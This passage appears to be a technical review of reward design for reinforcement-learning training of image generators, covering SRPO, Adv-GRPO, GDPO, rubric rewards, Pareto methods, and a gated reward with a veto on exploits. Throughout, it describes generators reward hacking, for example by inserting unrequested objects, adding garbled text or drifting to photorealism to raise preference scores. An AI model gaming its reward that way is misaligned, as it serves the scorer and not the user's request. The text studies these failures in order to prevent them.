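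$$r_{\text{relative}}(x) = r(x, \text{wanted}) - r(x, \text{unwanted})$$

Suppose a reddish picture scores 7 with "realistic photo" added to the prompt and 5 with "CG render" added, and the red tint adds 2 points to each score. If the reward is the difference between the scores, it is 2 with or without the tint, so adding red doesn't increase it.

SRPO follows the reward model's gradient directly instead of using a policy gradient. Shen, Li and colleagues applied it to FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators then rated images generated for 500 prompts.

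| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Same method as SRPO, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Ordinary training raised the HPSv2.1 score but made the pictures look less realistic to people, while SRPO made them look far more realistic without changing the score. The third row suggests that the relative reward was responsible, since the rest of the method produced no such gain on its own.

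The subtraction removes only biases that are equally strong under both wordings. If the reward model associates warm light with the words "realistic photo", the difference will still favour warm light. The wording also biases the generator towards realism, which is a poor target for someone who wants a CG render.

The method also depends on words that the reward model has learned. Common words in HPSv2's training data, such as "painting", worked well. Training with "cyberpunk", which was rarer, produced grid-like artefacts, and the ratings were mostly similar to the original model's.

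### Rewards that change during training

A designer can instead repair the reward as the generator learns to exploit it. Adv-GRPO, the method in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, compares the average reward of the generator's pictures with that of reference pictures. If the generator's average is higher, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and trains the reward model to score the references high and the generated pictures low. The loss is

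$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\big[\log R(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log(1 - R(x))\big]$$

If the generator has learned that purple pictures score well on PickScore, the update lowers the score for purple because the references are not especially purple. The generator then has to improve in some other way. The method changes only the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

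Human evaluators preferred the look of these pictures to those from ordinary Flow-GRPO training on PickScore in 70% of comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that PickScore's tendency to sacrifice image quality did not disappear completely. They also built a reward from DINOv2, a general vision network, by training a small classifier on its features to tell reference pictures from generated ones. Pictures from this version beat the original generator's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons.

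Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports updating the reward regularly, but only if the person revising it knows which qualities matter most at that moment and the model does not change too much between revisions. Adv-GRPO may not meet these conditions. It relies on the reference pictures to indicate which qualities matter most.

Another generator, Qwen-Image, produced the eight reference pictures for each prompt. The reward therefore moves towards resemblance to Qwen-Image's pictures, which is not the same as serving the user. If the generator in training produced a better picture than any of the references, the update would still treat it as a negative example. The reward model could also learn to distinguish the references from the generator's pictures by an irrelevant feature, such as slightly different contrast, and the generator would then copy the references' contrast.

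Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. If Qwen-Image sometimes draws a hand with six fingers, the reward model will learn to give some six-fingered hands high scores, and the updates will do little to stop the generator from drawing them.

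## Combining several rewards into one

When one reward leaves something out, a designer can add a second reward that covers it. A poster generator might get one reward for correct spelling and another for an attractive picture. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

In GRPO, a reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies from one output to the next, so two rewards with equal weights can have very different effects.

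### How spread changes the meaning of a weight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Seg*, derive this influence. Take one of the model's parameters, and let $S$ be the slope of an output's log-probability with respect to it, which statisticians call the score function. GRPO subtracts the mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation of the total, $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$. Since $S$ averages zero, the expected update is

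$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{mix}}}\,S\right] = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, S)}{\sigma_{\text{mix}}}$$

The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, and each covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Sun and colleagues use an unweighted sum. With weights, the result is

$$g = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_{\text{mix}}} \sum_{j} w_j\, \rho_j\, \sigma_j$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of reward $j$ and $\rho_j$ is its correlation with $S$. The fraction in front is the same for every reward, so the pull of reward $j$ is $w_j \rho_j \sigma_j$. If two rewards have equal weights and equal correlations but standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.05, the first pulls eight times as hard as the second.

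Giving the second reward a weight of 8 would balance the two only at first, because their standard deviations change during training. An all-or-nothing reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the outputs earn it, but only 0.1 when 99% do.

A reward's average has no influence, because GRPO subtracts it. Random noise in a reward has no expected pull either, because it does not correlate with $S$. But noise increases $\sigma_{\text{mix}}$, which weakens the pull of every reward in the sum.

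### Ranked rewards for boxes and points

Sun and colleagues tested the effect on VisionReasoner, whose reward gives points for boxes and centre points that pass fixed thresholds. They replaced the thresholds with raw values, such as the IoU itself, and added these up. They also tried a remedy that replaces each raw value with its rank among recent values:

1. The program measures box overlap, agreement in the number of objects, and the distance between predicted and true points.
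2. For each measure, it stores the latest 2,048 values, which cover about 16 training steps.
3. It replaces a new value with the share of stored values that are no higher.
4. The accuracy reward is the average of the three shares.

Suppose 90% of recent outputs had the right number of boxes, and the other 10% had four boxes for five objects, each with a raw score of 0.8. The standard deviation of the raw scores is 0.06. Ranking gives a right count a score of 1 and a wrong count 0.1, which raises the standard deviation to 0.27. A counting error then has about as much effect as a poor box.

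The table gives the average mask IoU, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter model that passes its boxes and points to SAM 2. The three RefCOCO benchmarks use fairly direct descriptions of objects, while ReasonSeg uses indirect ones that sometimes refer to several objects. The "look" instruction tells the model to mark the parts of its reasoning where it pays special attention to something in the picture.

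| Training | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 79.0 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Raw values | 80.0 | 76.3 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| Ranked values | 80.1 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 65.5 |
| Thresholds and "look" | 79.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Ranked values and "look" | 80.2 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 |

Raw values improved results on the direct descriptions but lowered ReasonSeg from 65.5 to 64.7. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the unequal spread of the rewards, but it is small and they report one figure per setting, so chance could also explain it. Ranking alone only brought ReasonSeg back to 65.5, while combining ranking with the "look" instruction raised it to 67.8, so the evidence that unequal spread was the main problem is fairly weak.

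The result also depends on how many values the program stores. ReasonSeg scores were 63.3 with a history of 1 step, 66.3 with 4, 67.8 with 16 and 65.2 with 64, a wider range than the gain over the thresholds. The full method still scored higher on ReasonSeg's separate test set, with 65.6 against 61.5 for the researchers' own run of VisionReasoner.

Ranking scores against recent history evens out their spread across many photographs, but GRPO compares outputs for one photograph. If all eight boxes for an easy object have nearly the same IoU, their ranks will also be close, and another measure can still dominate the comparison within that group.

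Each measure seemed to help. With box overlap alone, the model scored 57.8 on ReasonSeg. Adding the measure of agreement in number raised the score to 58.3, and adding the point measure raised it to 67.8, perhaps because SAM 2 uses the points to decide which object to outline.

### A six-part reward that trained badly

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, had less success combining several terms. Their model draws a box, is shown it on the photograph and corrects it twice. Their first reward had six parts, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, with 15 adjustable parameters. Training was unstable, and they report that the reward's variance stayed high and that the parts partly cancelled one another. For instance, a penalty for stagnation favours moving the box, while a reward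 for convergence presumably favours leaving it in place.

They then used the IoU of the final box plus 0.1 times the share of steps with a readable box, and training became stable. They mention this only as a remark about early experiments and give no figures, so we can't tell which of the six parts caused the instability. Even with stable training, the corrections reduced accuracy. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the trained model's first box was correct for 79.4% of test images and its last box for 73.9%.

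### Normalising each reward separately

Standardising each reward before adding them can also stop one reward from dominating. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes a GRPO advantage for each reward separately, adds these advantages, and rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Any weights apply to the standardised values.

Liu and colleagues developed the method mainly because GRPO discards information when it standardises the total reward. Suppose a generator draws birthday cards in groups of two, and each card can earn one point for the right number of balloons and one for correct spelling. In one group, the first card earns nothing and the second earns one point. In another, the first card earns nothing and the second earns both points. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups. Normalising each reward separately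 gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second, before the final rescaling, so a card that is right in both respects has a stronger effect on training.

Some ties remain. Liu and colleagues describe three outputs that each earn one point, two from the first reward and one from the second. They write that their method gives these outputs non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two rewards' standardised values are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for each output.

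Separate normalisation can also make a trivial difference count as much as a serious one. Suppose one card has the right number of balloons and an aesthetic score of 0.700, and the other has the wrong number and a score of 0.701. Within this group of two, each reward gives its preferred card an advantage of +1 and the other −1. The two rewards prefer different cards, so the cards tie. A plain sum would favour the card with the right number of balloons. Dividing by each reward's standard deviation over the whole batch avoids this problem, because aesthetic scores usually vary by much more than 0.001 between pictures.

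Liu and colleagues tested the method on language models that call software tools, solve mathematics problems or write code. It beat ordinary GRPO on all three tasks, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. *APE* (2026) uses the method to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, when a judging model scores several requirements at once.

Even with standardised rewards, weights may fail to express priorities. Liu and colleagues found that if one goal is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy goal whatever the weights. Their remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

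$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A card with four balloons instead of three would then earn nothing for its lighting, so good lighting could no longer make up for the extra balloon. But a generator that almost never draws three balloons would learn almost nothing about lighting.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward turns a request into a list of yes/no criteria, and the score is the fraction that a judging model marks as met. This combines many small rewards on a common scale. For the birthday card with three red balloons to the left of a cake, the criteria could be whether there are balloons, whether there are three, whether they are red, whether there is a cake, and whether the balloons are to its left. A card whose only fault is a fourth balloon would score 4/5, or 0.8.

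Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write such questions for 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, with an average of 18 questions per prompt. Questions can depend on one another, so if there is no cake, the program automatically counts "are the balloons to its left?" as a no. The image then loses two points out of five, which seems reasonable because it also fails the request about the cake's position.

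The longer the list of questions, the less each mistake lowers the reward. With 18 equally weighted questions, a wrong number of balloons lowers it by only about 0.06, even if the user cared most about the number. The questions may also be wrong or ambiguous, and Ban and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked theirs by hand.

### Learning the criteria from 256 comparisons

*AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns one short list of criteria that applies to every prompt, and it gives each criterion a weight. The method starts with 256 pairs of pictures for which people had chosen a favourite:

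1. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred the chosen picture, and turns its explanations into reusable criteria.
2. A judging model scores both pictures on each criterion. The score is the probability that it gives to the word "yes".
3. A regression finds the weights that best predict people's choices, and the program drops criteria that add little.
4. The program collects pairs that the weighted list still ranks wrongly, and the vision-language model proposes new criteria to explain them. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

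The regression is the Bradley-Terry model with a penalty on the size of the weights. If $\Delta s_{ij}$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected picture of pair $i$ on criterion $j$, it minimises

$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \ln \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \Delta s_{ij}\Big)$$

The penalty on absolute values pushes the weights of weak or redundant criteria to exactly zero. Suppose "the number of objects is right" has a weight of 2 and "the lighting is attractive" has a weight of 0.5. If card A scores 0.6 higher than card B on number and 0.4 lower on lighting, its weighted total is higher by 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose card A.

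The final list keeps only criteria with positive weights. With a negative weight, meeting a criterion would lower the reward, which would be hard for a designer to interpret. Excluding negatively weighted criteria also raised accuracy on MMRB2, from 59.2% to 60.1% in one version and from 56.8% to 58.2% in another.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the finished method predicted 62.5% of the choices on MMRB2. HPSv3 and the same judge comparing pairs without criteria each predicted 59.4%. But on HPSv3's own test votes, HPSv3 reached 74.0% and the finished method 63.9%. The learned criteria therefore seem most useful when a designer has few votes or the pictures differ from those that existing reward models were trained on.

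The rubric also worked better than HPSv3 as a training reward. On short prompts from TIIF, a benchmark of how well generators follow instructions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 65.3% to 71.6% with the rubric and to 68.8% with HPSv3. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, its score rose from 61.0% to 62.7% with the rubric but fell to 58.8% with HPSv3. In one example, the prompt was for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score.

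In a human study, 30 people each saw 20 sets of four pictures, one from the original generator and three from differently trained versions. They chose the rubric-trained version's picture 44.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is about what 600 independent choices would give, but the choices covered only 20 prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

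### Pareto methods for conflicting rewards

A sum always lets a gain on one reward make up for a loss on another. Pareto methods instead compare outputs on all the rewards at once. Output A dominates output B if A is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The outputs that no other output dominates form the Pareto front.

Suppose a generator draws four posters:

| Poster | Text accuracy | Visual appeal |
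|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A dominates C, and all three other posters dominate D. A and B are on the front because neither beats the other on both rewards.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POCA*, use this to filter training examples for generators that draw text, after finding conflicting reward signals in 50 of 100 training samples. Their method keeps outputs on the front as good examples and outputs that dominate nothing as bad examples, and gives all others an advantage of zero. In the table, A and B would be good examples and D a bad one, and the method would ignore C. They also move gradually from easy prompts to hard ones, and report better text accuracy, prompt matching and preference scores.

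The filter is least useful when the rewards strongly conflict. If every gain in text accuracy comes with a loss of appeal, no poster dominates another, so all of them count as both good and bad examples and the filter removes nothing. Computing the advantages still requires combining the rewards in some way, which again means choosing weights.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that rewards can conflict during training. They trained a generator using only the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, as the reward. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but two preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

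They also argue that a single target score for all prompts encourages reward hacking, because faithful images for some prompts cannot reach it. A plain black icon may never score as high as a mountain landscape, so a generator pushed to raise the icon's score may add unwanted decoration. Their method therefore generates 50 pictures for each prompt and uses that prompt's own Pareto front as the target. Optimal transport pairs the weaker pictures with points on the front in the way that minimizes the total distance between their scores. Training then follows the reward models' gradients to reduce those distances.

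During training, GPT-4o checks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds them, the program drops the reward being hacked and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In the main experiment, this left two of the four rewards, HP and ICT. ICT scores how well the picture matches the prompt. The table shows how often a trained generator's picture scored higher than the original generator's on both remaining rewards, how often it scored higher on all four, and how often it scored lower on all four.

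| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Sum with equal weights | 26.6% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Sum with more weight on ICT and HP | 29.5% | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Average of four single-reward models | 27.0% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

HP alone did better than either weighted sum in the first two columns, so adding weaker rewards to a strong one can make the result worse. The Pareto method did best, but it improved on all four rewards in only about one picture in six. The first column favours it somewhat, because that column covers the two rewards the method kept.

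Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the Pareto method's pictures to the original generator's in 76% of comparisons, to those from a weighted sum in 80%, and to those from HP alone in 61%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding a good reward and dropping the bad ones.

A Pareto front also does not show which of its options a user wants. Posters A and B are both on it, but a shop that needs a legible price would choose A and a decorator might choose B.

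### Gates for strict and open prompts

Ban and colleagues built a combined reward for FLUX.2-dev from a preference reward and two rubrics. The faithfulness rubric is the checklist of requested content, so it cannot penalise additions. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness tended to insert extra objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

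The constraint rubric therefore checks whether the picture is free of anything the user did not request. But applying it to every prompt led the generator to remove harmless background detail and leave blank white space. The prompt "cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, unlike a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background".

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint rubric counts only for strict prompts, which make up about 31% of the training set. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and their labels matched Gemini's on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. Applying the rubric only to strict prompts raised the win rate over the original generator, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 0.605 to 0.642 with the Arena reward model. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rate rose from 0.520 to 0.581.

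Ban and colleagues standardise each of the three rewards over the whole batch and add them with equal weights:

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

The gate $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. The bar over the preference term marks a further adjustment, the veto.

### A veto that removes the profit from an exploit

After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures on which the new generator had failed. It had repeatedly added garbled text that nobody had requested and made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

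Each fault has its own detector question. For garbled text, the judging model checks one picture. For the drift towards photographs, it compares the picture with one from the original generator, in both orders, because a change in style is hard to detect from a single picture. Each detector applies only where the fault would go against the prompt, so the style detector is off when the prompt asks for a photograph.

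If a detector finds a fault, the indicator $v$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The preference term becomes

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\, 0)$$

Suppose an image generated for an open prompt has a preference score of 1.2 and a faithfulness score of −0.5. The total is 0.7, so training would probably make the image more likely. If a detector finds garbled text in the image, the preference score drops to 0 and the total to −0.5. If the preference score were already negative, say −0.3, it would not change, and the total would be −0.8 with or without the garbled text.

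The veto works in one direction only, so a picture earns nothing for being free of faults. Ban and colleagues compared this with adding the detectors' verdicts to the sum as a fourth reward:

| Preference reward and judge | Added term | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward, Gemini | 0.526 | 0.635 |
| Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | 0.473 | 0.567 |
| PickScore, Gemini | 0.419 | 0.571 |
| PickScore, GPT-5.4 | 0.411 | 0.585 |

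They attribute the difference to the added term, which gives the generator a new target, since it can raise its reward simply by satisfying the detectors. Adding a term can still work. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their other rewards, realism improved in every run.

The veto removes the reward gained from a fault but does not penalize the fault. A picture with garbled text and a vetoed preference score of 0 still ranks above an equally faithful clean picture with a preference score of −0.3. Training could therefore reinforce the garbled text in a group where most pictures are unattractive.

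### Averaging two trained models

The veto did not raise the overall win rate, which was 0.642 without the detectors and 0.635 with them, as judged by Gemini. But the two versions lost on mostly different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the generator clearly lost to the original on 204 without the detectors and 234 with them, and only 92 of these prompts were the same. With the detectors, more of its wins also came from clean text and following the prompt.

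Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the two. Each training run had left FLUX.2-dev's original parameters unchanged and learned a small set of adjustments, $\Delta\theta$, to add to them. The final generator uses

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_2$$

and needs no more training. The table gives the win rates over the original generator, where 0.5 means no improvement. In every row except faithfulness only, the preference reward was either the Arena model or PickScore.

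| Reward | Gemini, Arena | GPT-5.4, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| With gated constraints | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| With gated constraints and veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
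| Average of the last two (full recipe) | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The preference and faithfulness rewards each gave little or no improvement alone, but combining them produced better results than the original generator according to both judges. This is the clearest evidence in the study for combining rewards. The benefit of the later steps is less certain. With the Arena reward, the gated constraints gave almost no benefit when GPT-5.4 was the judge (0.557 to 0.561), but a clear one when Gemini was.

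Averaging models trained with different rewards also worked better than averaging two checkpoints from one run, which scored 0.644 with the Arena reward and Gemini as judge. Ba and colleagues had poor results from averaging, but each of their four models was trained on a single reward. Ban and colleagues averaged two models that had each been trained on a combination of rewards, so neither was badly one-sided.

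For comparison, they ran an existing recipe that trains on a weighted combination of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores, with object and text checks in some stages. It won only 29% of comparisons according to Gemini and 40% according to GPT-5.4. The recipe also uses different rewards, so the weighted sum may not be the only cause of its low win rates.

### How far the results can be trusted

The 95% interval for the full recipe with the Arena reward and Gemini runs from 0.635 to 0.683, well above the interval for preference only, 0.480 to 0.533. These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs, and Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. A difference as small as 0.642 against 0.660 could disappear in a second run. They also picked the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report results, which slightly inflates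 every score. On 791 MMRB2 prompts not used to choose checkpoints, the full recipe scored 0.601 and preference only scored 0.527.

The strongest evidence comes from human comparisons on Arena's public leaderboard, where Ban and colleagues entered the trained generator. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1133, the version with gated constraints 1190, and the version with the full recipe 1202. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The reported margins of error are 14 points for the original and 13 for the full recipe, so the overall gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the full recipe's 12-point gain over the version with gated constraints could be.

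A second generator, Ideogram-4, gained less. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1224 without any veto or averaging. Training had damaged its ability to draw text, so Ban and colleagues added a fourth reward for legible words. The set of rewards may need a similar adjustment for each new generator.

The detectors cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. If the generator found a third way to raise the preference reward, such as adding a decorative border, nothing in the formula would stop it until a person examined the failures and wrote another question. The safeguards may also miss the same flaws as the reward model, because Qwen3.6-27B answers the rubric and detector questions and the Arena reward model started from the same network.

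All six authors list Arena as an affiliation. Arena runs the leaderboard, and its users supplied the training prompts and the votes used to train the Arena reward model, so the reward and the leaderboard can share the voters' biases. The PickScore results are somewhat reassuring, because PickScore was not trained on Arena's votes and the full recipe still won about 62% of comparisons according to both judges. But those judges were models, and a live test run by someone else would be better evidence.
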